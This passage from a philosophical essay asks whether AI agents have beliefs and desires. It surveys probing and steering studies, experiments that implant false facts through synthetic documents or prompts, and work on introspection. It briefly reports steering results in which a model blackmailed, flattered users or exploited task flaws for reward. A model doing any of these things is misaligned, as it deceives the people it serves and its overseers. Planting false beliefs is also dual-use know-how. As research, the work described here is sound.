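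The causal-profile reading may fail for an AI's supposed beliefs about its own feelings. Some philosophers hold that if you believe you are in pain, then you are in pain. If they are right, a system without feelings couldn't believe that it was in pain, whatever causal profile its states had. Block rejects this principle. Even if it is true, it wouldn't affect a system's other beliefs, such as those about trains.

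### Do language models lack the necessary intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make an argument about language models in particular:

1. A speaker's words have a meaning only if she has certain intentions and beliefs about them.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

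Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is enough that her thought about the animal explains why she spoke, even if she never put this intention into words.

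Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is about the meaning of a model's outputs, and an agent could in principle have beliefs even if its words meant nothing. But if the sentences in the booking agent's memory are meaningless, they can't be beliefs about trains. The support for the second premise also counts against finding such beliefs elsewhere in the model. Before a model processes any text, a program splits it into fragments that often don't match the units of meaning, and replaces each fragment with a number. The same network design can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language. Engineers train the model to predict the next fragment, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye think its beliefs, if it has any, are about which fragments tend to occur together.

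They also say that the model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the first stage of processing. At later stages, the model changes each word's numbers in response to the surrounding words, so "bat" in a passage about caves ends up with a different representation from "bat" in a passage about cricket. The point about training is also inconclusive. Evolution selected our ancestors for how successfully they reproduced, but most of our beliefs are not about reproduction.

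The comparison between Sita and a model is more persuasive. When Sita chooses how to word directions, all her options express the same thought. A model's words are selected partly at random, and it may give contradictory answers when asked the same question several times, which makes it hard to say that one stable thought explains them all. How often this happens depends on the model and the question, though, and people also contradict themselves.

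Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, used in the same patterns, but with completely different meanings. A model trained on their writing would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. Like Stich's replicas, this case shows that a model's weights don't by themselves determine what its words are about, but it doesn't show that the words are about nothing. Oscar and Twoscar are also the same inside, and each of them still refers to something when he says "water".

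Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection between an inner representation and what someone says, which is itself a kind of causal profile. They can therefore deny that language models have intentions without rejecting causal profiles. Their second premise would be in doubt if researchers found states in a model that were connected to its outputs in this way.

### Which of these objections depend on AI?

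Some of the objections apply just as strongly outside AI. Block's dilemma about detail arises for snakes and Martians, and Stich's argument was about people. Armstrong and Mindermann were also concerned with human preferences. If belief requires consciousness, a causal profile that omits consciousness is incomplete for people too, although people would still have beliefs because they are conscious. The charge of empty explanation also applies to people, but only when someone identifies a desire by a single effect. Experiments on AI systems can't answer Block or Stich, because each could accept every result and still ask what "belief" requires.

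The population problem mainly affects AI. Humans belong to a species, and what is typical of that species can't be changed quickly by making more copies of one member, as it could be for a population of AI systems. Nor could we work out which population to compare a retrained agent with by gathering more evidence about the agent. But the problem arises only if we follow Lewis in making belief relative to a population, and we can avoid it by using the agent's own causal profile instead.

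Other objections depend on facts about particular systems. Researchers can test whether a model mostly retrieves memorised text, whether they can change one thing it has learned without disturbing the rest, and whether a stable inner state explains its answers to different wordings of the same question. The results could favour the critics. For example, if changing what a model had stored about one train always changed its answers about many unrelated things, Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument would apply to it, and the sentences in an agent's memory file would be the only good candidates left for its separate beliefs.

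## What have experiments found in language models that "belief" or "desire" might pick out?

Suppose an engineer finds a pattern of activity that occurs inside the booking agent's language model whenever the agent has read that a train is cancelled. On the causal-profile reading, she has to establish three things before she can call this pattern a belief. First, it must carry the right content, so it should depend on whether the text says the train is cancelled, not just on whether the word "cancelled" appears. Second, the model must use it, because a pattern can carry information without affecting what the model does next. Third, altering it must change the agent's behaviour as a change of belief would, so that the agent offers the 9:40 again, answers "yes" when asked whether that train is running, and stops searching for alternatives.

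Altering an agent's desire to arrive by noon, by contrast, should change which trains it chooses but not what it says about the timetable. An experiment that doesn't separate effects on choices from effects on statements may show that a model represents something without showing whether the model believes it, wants it or is only considering it.

### Reading and changing a model's states

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes for each word of a text. In probing, researchers train a separate program, the probe, to guess something about the text from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. In steering, researchers edit the activations while the model is running and see how its output changes.

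Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why both techniques are necessary. Their example is a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes could then classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from that. To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the activations so that the probe classified a square as a different colour, and found that the model's next moves fitted the altered board.

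This is good evidence that the model has a state with content and uses it. It is weaker evidence of belief, because the model used the state for only one purpose. A belief about the board should be useful for other goals too, such as trying to lose the game.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a belief, unlike a grammatical feature, has no single output to look for, because its effect depends on what else the system is trying to do. After the word "People", a model will probably predict "are", and if researchers edit its representation of "People" from plural to singular, it should predict "is". But a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive will both do better with more true beliefs, even though they will say different things.

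### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a state inside a language model is belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What the state must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | be mostly right about things the model should know | it marks "Paris is in France" as true |
| Coherence | fit together logically and survive rewording | if it marks "the 9:40 is cancelled" as true, it marks "the 9:40 is not cancelled" as false |
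| Uniformity | work in the same way across subjects | one pattern marks truths about trains, cities and numbers |
| Use | guide the model's output as a belief would | altering it changes which train the agent books |

Of these, use is the closest to Lewis's causal profile. To illustrate it, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief.

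Accuracy is a more contentious condition for belief, since someone who had been deceived all her life would still believe things. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that requiring only reasonable beliefs might be more satisfying philosophically. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test, and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. Uniformity is also partly a practical requirement. It is not a platitude of folk psychology that a person stores beliefs about trains and beliefs about numbers in the same way. A model could therefore fail this standard and still satisfy Lewis's theory, though researchers would have a harder time reading its beliefs.

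Early attempts to read truth from activations relied on a single standard, either accuracy or coherence. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Collin Burns and colleagues had searched for coherence instead, but their method also failed when negations were involved. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many other properties coincide with truth on a limited set of examples. A probe might instead detect what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online.

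Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then tested whether a model uses its internal representation of truth by altering activations and checking whether the model changed its verdict on a statement. They also found that truth sometimes corresponded to different patterns in affirmative and negated statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. These experiments concerned a model's judgements of isolated sentences, so they left open whether the same states would guide the model when it performed a task.

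### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can also look for beliefs by trying to create them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were easy to accept, such as a made-up event dated after the model's training data ended. Others were technical errors that sounded plausible, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

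They compared three methods. For prompting, they wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and used the most effective. For mechanistic editing, they changed particular weights to replace one association with another. For synthetic document finetuning, they had another model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true. They then trained the model under study on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

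Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model would apply an implanted claim, and not just repeat it, by giving it tasks where the claim mattered indirectly. After implanting the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Prompting and document training both led the model to use most of the implanted claims in such tasks, but mechanistic editing usually did not.

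The methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the fact, but the model trained on documents usually kept it unless it was very implausible, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, another model they tested. This makes it less likely that the trained models were pretending, since a model told to pretend did much worse when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

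Not every implanted fact behaved like a single belief, however. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A person who did this would seem not to believe the law, or to be keeping two parts of her mind apart. Resisting correction also may not always be a sign of belief. Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, so a model that keeps a false claim through every good objection might have more of the stability expected of a belief but less of the responsiveness. People's knowledge of familiar facts also resists bad arguments, but the objections here were correct.

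Slocum and colleagues also applied ordinary truth probes to the model's activations. The probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the claims they replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained new probes on these and 20 other facts, leaving out one topic at a time and testing the probe on it. The probes still detected most of the false facts, but they missed all the false reports of events after the training data ended and three of five false reports of earlier events.

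A probe that detects the fact may be responding to something unusual about the documents rather than to the model's disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages. The experiment best tested belief's role in inference and its effects on practical tasks. It didn't identify the state that produced these effects, or vary the model's goals to see whether the fact combined with each of them as a belief should.

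### Believing what the prompt says

An agent usually learns about today's trains from text that a program puts in the model's prompt, not from further training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to treat any statement in a marked part of its instructions as something it already knew. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about. They then gave the model false facts that it had not seen in training.

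One of these facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The questions didn't mention the fact or any dispute about it. For example, a user might ask for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that accounted for climate and altitude. An answer counted towards the "belief rate" only if it agreed with the fact and never named the instructions as its source, even in the model's written reasoning.

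On simple questions, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised it to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86, although the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On questions that required using the fact in inferences or estimates, this method did nearly as well as training a separate model on each fact, except for events after the original training data ended. It did worse when users pushed back.

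The original model's low score leaves out answers that followed a false fact but named its source. In a smaller experiment, the model followed new false facts in 30% of its answers, but only 8% did so without naming the source. Someone can name a source and still hold the belief. A traveller who has just read a notice can say "according to the board, it's cancelled" and believe that it is. Citing its record would even help the booking agent's user, who could then check it. Sutradhar and Roger exclude such answers because they want the false fact to work like knowledge from the original training, a narrower standard than belief in the ordinary sense.

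They also applied the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's activations into the words they tend to make it produce, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". A false statement in the instructions produced many of these words in the original model, but in the trained model it produced about as few as a true statement did. This suggests that the trained model wasn't marking the statement as false while acting as if it were true, though it doesn't show that the model had a separate state marking the statement as true.

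Sutradhar and Roger trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. This raised the belief rate in several tests but made the measure harder to trust, because the model might have learned to stop mentioning the source without believing the fact any more than before. They also do not claim that the model believes false statements about its own situation, since it may just be doing what its instructions suggest.

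One of their results bears on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's objection that networks have no separate states for separate beliefs. Training a model on a single false fact reduced its ability to tell real things from invented ones, so the change spread well beyond that fact. Training on many facts, each tied to a statement in the instructions, preserved most of this ability. A temporary belief that depends on the prompt may therefore be easier to separate from the model's other knowledge than a lasting belief stored in its weights.

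### One degree of belief behind many decisions

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, uses behaviour alone to test whether a model's decisions vary with how strongly it believes something, which neither of the previous experiments measured. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For every case, each model answered 16 separate prompts, some for a probability and others for a decision.

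If the model acts on one degree of belief, a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 should predict its answers to all 16 prompts. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how the model responds to that prompt and are the same for every case. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers inferred $z$ for a new case from some of the answers and used it to predict the other answers.

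For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive benefit of using all the other answers.

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different words. Suppose a bet wins $r$ points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about the expected number of points should take it when

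$$rz - (1-z) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad z > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

With $r = 2$, she should bet if she thinks the event has more than a one-in-three chance of happening. The same threshold applies if her goal is to avoid errors and missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models used noticeably different thresholds for these equivalent problems, and often needed more confidence before accepting a bet. The differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined closely.

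This is the most direct evidence so far that something in models plays the role that Lewis's Action platitude gives to belief. A single degree of belief combined with several sets of payoffs to produce roughly the right decisions. But the prompts supplied the payoffs, so the experiment didn't test whether the models had desires of their own. It also didn't test for an inner state. The number $z$ could summarise several processes that happen to agree, so the objection that no single thing fills the role is still open.

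The researchers also asked whose belief they were measuring. They had two models write five pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for probabilities several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So two running copies with the same weights and the same evidence can have different degrees of belief. This favours looking at the individual copy when we ask what an agent believes.

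A system can make predictable decisions without having perfectly coherent beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' representations with a formal theory of how degrees of belief should fit together and finds little exact agreement. It treats the theory as a standard that models can meet to different degrees. This approach seems right for people too, since they also break the rules of probability. But the study used controlled factual statements that were true, false or neither, so its results may not apply to an agent dealing with a changing timetable.

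### Do models have stable preferences?

Desires are harder to study than beliefs, because there is no correct answer to check a preference against. Much of the work therefore starts by testing whether a model's preferences are coherent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. They then tried to give each outcome a number, its utility, so that models would tend to choose the outcome with the higher number. This fails if a model prefers the train to the coach, the coach to a taxi and the taxi to the train, because the train's number would have to be higher than itself. Such preferences break a rule called transitivity.

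Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted a scale of utilities better than smaller models' choices did. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports the same trend, with fewer violations of transitivity in larger models. Mazeika's team also found that probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, which suggests that the models carry information about their choices.

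Coherent choices don't establish that a model has desires. A model could answer consistently because it has learned which outcomes a decent assistant would call better, without being disposed to bring any of them about, just as someone can know a friend's taste in films without sharing it. An experiment that asks only for choices between descriptions tests whether the supposed desires can be ranked, but not whether they guide action together with beliefs, or whether the model stops pursuing an outcome once it believes the outcome has happened.

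Some apparent preferences also change with the wording of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers about cultural values varied considerably with the format of the options. Human survey answers depend on wording too, but if a small change in format regularly reverses a system's choice, we can infer little from that choice about what the system would do elsewhere.

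In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung asked models which topics they preferred, then let them move around a virtual environment and choose which topics to pursue. They attached costs and rewards to some choices. The models' choices often matched their stated preferences, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. When the researchers reworded a wellbeing questionnaire without changing its meaning, the models' answers were not consistent.

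Comparing a model's stated preferences with its choices when those choices have consequences comes closer to testing the profile of desire, because the same state might produce both. But the virtual environment was still made of text, and a model that had said it liked a topic might choose that topic to stay in character. To tell a desire from staying in character, researchers would need to change the supposed desire inside the model and see whether its statements and choices changed together.

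*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) discusses experiments in which Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues altered a model's representations of emotions. The changes affected how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered its users or exploited flaws in a task to get a reward without doing what the task was for. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend this kind of intervention for testing whether a model uses a representation.

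The evidence is less complete by their other standards. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, it partly supports coherence and has not established uniformity, while accuracy has no direct analogue for emotions. Accuracy has no direct analogue for desire either, since arriving late does not make a desire to arrive by noon inaccurate. A better counterpart to accuracy for desire might be Stalnaker's condition that the state should tend to lead to its own satisfaction when the system's beliefs are true.

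The emotion experiments also don't show what the model wanted. Someone might resort to blackmail because she wants to keep her job or because she wants a promotion. An emotion that made blackmail more likely could work through either desire, or by weakening her restraint. To find a desire, researchers would have to show that a state favours the same outcome when the means of reaching it change. If they blocked one route, the system should look for another, as the booking agent does when it finds the 9:10 full and tries the coach.

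### States that a model can both report and use

People can often say what they believe and want, and what they say usually has some connection to the states that guide their actions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in October 2025), Lindsey tested for this connection by adding the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it noticed anything. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could distinguish a correct report from a plausible invention.

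In some situations, models detected the inserted concept and named it correctly. Some could also recall an earlier intention and use it to tell their own words from words the experimenter had inserted into their responses. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, generally did best. When he asked models to "think about" a concept, their activations for that concept changed.

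Later work narrowed the result. Macar, Li Yang and colleagues found that models with publicly available weights detected inserted concepts at modest rates and never reported one when none had been inserted. The models lacked this ability before they were trained as assistants. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that large models of this kind could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify what it was. Their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete concepts.

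If a model can detect only that something is odd, its report is too unspecific to count as knowledge of a particular belief, just as a person can know that she has forgotten something without knowing what. Even a correct report of an inserted concept tests only part of the profile. Inserting the concept of a train, for example, doesn't distinguish between believing that a train is late, hoping that it is late and having a tune about trains in one's head.

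*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, deals with both the reporting and the use of representations. It introduced the Jacobian lens that Sutradhar and Roger later used. The lens measures an activation's average effect, across many contexts, on the words a model eventually produces (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). It can therefore find concepts that a model is ready to mention but hasn't mentioned. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these representations the J-space and compare it with the brain's global workspace, whose contents are supposed to be available for speech, reasoning and flexible use.

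*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, an online summary of the work, uses France as an example. Once the concept of France is active in this space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the space, the model still held ordinary conversations but lost more demanding abilities. Most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, doesn't depend on the space.

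This is better evidence than a probe could give that a model uses one state for several purposes, which is an important feature of belief. But the concept of France is not a belief about France. The model also needs a state that connects France with Paris, and if it can recall simple facts without the J-space, many of its standing beliefs must be stored elsewhere. The J-space more plausibly holds the beliefs that are currently active than everything the model believes.

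Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who have long studied the workspace theory in people, respond to the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* If belief doesn't require consciousness, we don't need to settle whether Claude is conscious before asking whether it has beliefs.

### From concepts to whole thoughts

Much of this work still lacks what Chalmers calls "propositional interpretability", which means finding out a system's attitudes to complete propositions. "Conceptual interpretability" means finding out only which concepts the system is using. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, which could be a belief, a goal, a degree of confidence or only a supposition.

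His long-term aim is "thought logging", a record of all the most relevant attitudes that a system has over time. For the booking agent, part of the log might look like this:

| Moment | Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| at the start | goal | the traveller arrives by noon |
| after reading the notice | belief | the 9:40 is cancelled |
| while comparing options | supposition | the traveller takes the coach |
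| before booking | 90% confidence | the 9:10 has a free seat |

None of the experiments described above comes close to producing such a log. A probe for truth might supply the second line if someone had thought to ask about the 9:40. The Jacobian lens might show that "coach" was active, but not that the agent was supposing something about it. Smolin and Wilder's method could estimate the 90%, but only after many questions about a single proposition. The agent's written reasoning may look like a log, but critics have pointed out that the text a model writes doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

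Chalmers connects this aim with the older philosophical problem of radical interpretation, in which an interpreter starts with no knowledge of a person's beliefs, desires or meanings and has to work them out. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while Lewis allowed her to use every physical fact about the person, though in practice nobody had most of these facts. With AI systems, researchers have a complete record of the weights and activations, so they are nearly in the position Lewis imagined, but they lack a way to work out beliefs and desires from these numbers.

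Chalmers also allows for "generalized propositional attitudes", so that researchers can begin without first deciding whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat, for example, may represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. A successful log therefore would not by itself show that "belief" and "desire" refer to anything in the system, because it might record only attitudes like the thermostat's, in a much more complicated form.

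### Representations without settled desires

Goldstein and Levinstein made a similar distinction in 2024 between having representations and having a full folk psychology. They took five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argued that language models meet all of them. The models' inner states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, and support familiar kinds of reasoning. The structure of these states also mirrors what they represent. For example, the relations between a model's representations of colours resemble the relations between the colours. Finally, the states result from selection, because training keeps the changes that improve a model's predictions.

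Goldstein and Levinstein considered three reasons to doubt that language models have representations: the models have no senses, their training rewards only predicting text, and they might rely on memorised passages. They thought none of these showed that models lack representations. The Othello model is a useful example for the last two, because it tracked the board even though its training rewarded only predicting moves and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

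They were less confident that models have beliefs and desires, which on nearly every theory also require stable dispositions to act. They asked whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as attempts to reach goals, and found the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concluded that AI agents do have beliefs and desires, but those agents have memory and plans, which give them a longer record of action than a model has on its own.

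The later experiments make the case for belief stronger than it was in 2024. In the most capable models, a single degree of belief now predicts decisions across many differently worded prompts, and an implanted fact can affect tasks several inferences away from it. Nobody has yet published an equally good result for desire, which would show that changing one state makes a system pursue a different outcome by whatever means are available, while its beliefs stay the same. Until someone does, an engineer has better grounds for saying her booking agent thinks the 9:40 is cancelled than for saying it wants the traveller to arrive by noon.

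## Can the words refer in an AI without naming a causal profile?

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them. On their view, "wants" can refer to a real property of a booking agent even if no single state inside the agent has the causal profile of a desire. The property belongs to the agent as a whole and shows in what it does and what it would do in other situations. Interpretationists therefore need a standard for choosing between interpretations and a reason to think that the best one describes something real.

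### What makes one interpretation better than another?

Donald Davidson's radical interpreter has only a speaker's behaviour as evidence. She notices that he accepts a sentence when it rains and rejects it when it doesn't. To know what the sentence means, she has to know what he believes about the weather, but she can't learn what he believes until she knows what his sentences mean. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is for her to assume that he is mostly right and consistent, and to look for meanings that make him so. Davidson thought that if every interpretation made a creature's beliefs mostly false and incoherent, the creature would have no beliefs.

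Daniel Dennett turned the idea into a method of prediction. We can predict some things from the laws of physics and others from their design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. A third method, which he called the intentional stance, is to work out what a system ought to believe and want in its situation, and then expect it to act rationally. Someone playing chess against a computer does this when she expects it to take her undefended queen. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* applies the method to language models, and observes that thinking about graphics cards and network layers hardly helps someone write a prompt.

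David Lewis saw that rationality alone allows too many interpretations of what a person believes and wants. If a man buys an umbrella, we could say that he wants to stay dry, or that he wants a saucer of mud and believes that buying umbrellas is the way to get one. Either interpretation makes his purchase rational. Lewis therefore also required that the beliefs be reasonable given the person's evidence, and that the desires be reasonable for such a person to have. He combined these requirements with causal profiles, whereas Dennett did not require a separate inner state for each belief. Lewis's condition on desires is harder to apply to an AI agent, because we have little idea which basic desires would be reasonable for a program to have.

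### Are the patterns real?

"Best interpreted" can suggest that whether a system has beliefs depends on who is interpreting it. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett answered that a pattern in some data is real if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing every item. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. A certain arrangement of five cells, called a glider, travels diagonally across an empty grid, moving one cell every four steps. Although the rule doesn't mention gliders, a person who knows about them can say at once where one will be in 400 steps, while someone who ignores them has to compute every cell. Those predictions will sometimes be wrong because something is in the glider's way, and Dennett accepted such errors in exchange for a short description.

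He thought beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind in behaviour. Martians who could track every particle in a stockbroker's body might predict the exact movements he makes to order some shares, but they would miss that he would have placed the same order by telephone or by letter.

Experiments can look for such a pattern in language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's answers to 16 prompts from a single degree of belief. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. They then fitted their description to decisions worded in two ways, such as probability thresholds and costs of error, and used it to predict decisions worded as bets. They also fitted it to two subject areas and predicted the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker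 ones. A description that works on new kinds of cases is better evidence of a real pattern than one that only summarises the answers it was fitted to.

Even if the pattern is real, "belief" might not refer to it, just as XYZ is real on Twin Earth but is not water. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give two reasons to think it does. People in ancient times correctly ascribed beliefs to one another while holding false theories of the body, and aliens with a completely different internal architecture could plausibly have beliefs too. The first reason gives little support, since ancient people also used "water" correctly without knowing any chemistry. The second is evidence against the view that "belief" refers to a hidden organisation found in humans, but a functionalist can accept that such aliens have beliefs, as with Lewis's Martian.

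### McCarthy's thermostat

In 1979, the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that we can ascribe beliefs to very simple machines. His example was a thermostat with only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He thought an ascription was legitimate if it gave the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helped us predict, repair or improve the machine.

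McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He included it because a general theory is simpler if it covers the trivial cases, which is also why mathematicians count 0 and 1 as numbers. Lederman and Mahowald's version of interpretationism is stricter. They judge a hypothesis about a system's attitudes by how accurate its predictions are, how many independently described situations it covers, and how easily we can derive the predictions. It must also compare well with the alternatives. For a thermostat, "the switch closes below 18 degrees" is just as easy to use as "it believes the room is too cold", and is more useful for predicting when the device will fail.

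### The argument from newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to answer a question about meaning. Some people think language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written and have no thoughts. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because a causal chain links it to someone who wrote the name. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even new sentences can inherit meaning in this way. The model takes each word from human text, and it combines words intelligibly because the text it learned from was intelligible.

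Newly coined names don't fit this account. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution, grew paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, yet nobody had used it for him before. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them. Their argument is roughly this:

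1. Some names that language models coin refer to particular things.
2. A new name refers to a thing only if someone intends to use it for that thing.
3. In these cases, no human being has the necessary intention.
4. So language models have intentions.

They present this as some evidence for the conclusion, not proof, and spend most of their effort defending the claim about human beings. The intention can't come from the people who rated the model's answers during training, because a model without that training could probably coin names too. It can't come from the developers, because one team might build a model only to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It doesn't have to come from the user either, since a random process might produce the same prompt. Nor can the reader supply it. If a frog evolved to croak something that sounded like "rain"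 before wet nights, we could learn about the weather from it, but its croak still wouldn't be an English word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who also tie meaning to intentions, would reject the first premise and say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. The second premise is also doubtful. Suppose someone accidentally starts a program that replaces every "Robespierre" in an encyclopedia with a random string of letters. The string seems to refer to Robespierre throughout the altered article, though the program has no intentions. The picture is the better example because there was no earlier name to replace, so it can't be explained in the same way.

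The general case for interpretationism doesn't depend on names. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may write that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle derive this from the model's weights, but it is far easier to predict by supposing that the model believes what it was told. We can make such predictions even when the model invents a fact. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to say that her office is in Cambridge. If its other answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, we could predict too little by supposing that it had beliefs about her. If its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

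### What does ChatGPT want?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the theory to desire in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). In their definition, as quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires predicts its actions sufficiently well. We therefore test beliefs and desires together, as parts of one hypothesis.

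As it stands, this definition would let us say that the booking agent wants a saucer of mud. "It wants to get the traveller there by noon" predicts the agent's actions, but so does "it wants mud and believes that punctual travellers bring it". An interpretationist has to add that the second hypothesis is worse because nothing in the agent's records could have led it to such a belief. This addition excludes absurd hypotheses, but it is less effective against the hypothesis that the agent only wants to seem helpful, since developers might well produce such an agent by rewarding answers that people like.

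*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is harder with models than with animals. We can usually assume that a dog wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, we are unsure of both its desires and its beliefs. In conversation, there is also little difference between what a model does and what it says, so when it contradicts itself, we have no separate action to show which statement to trust. The booking agent is easier to interpret because it also acts. If it tells the traveller that the 9:40 is running and then spends her money on a ticket for the 9:10, we can compare its statement with its purchase.

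### Belief on the surface

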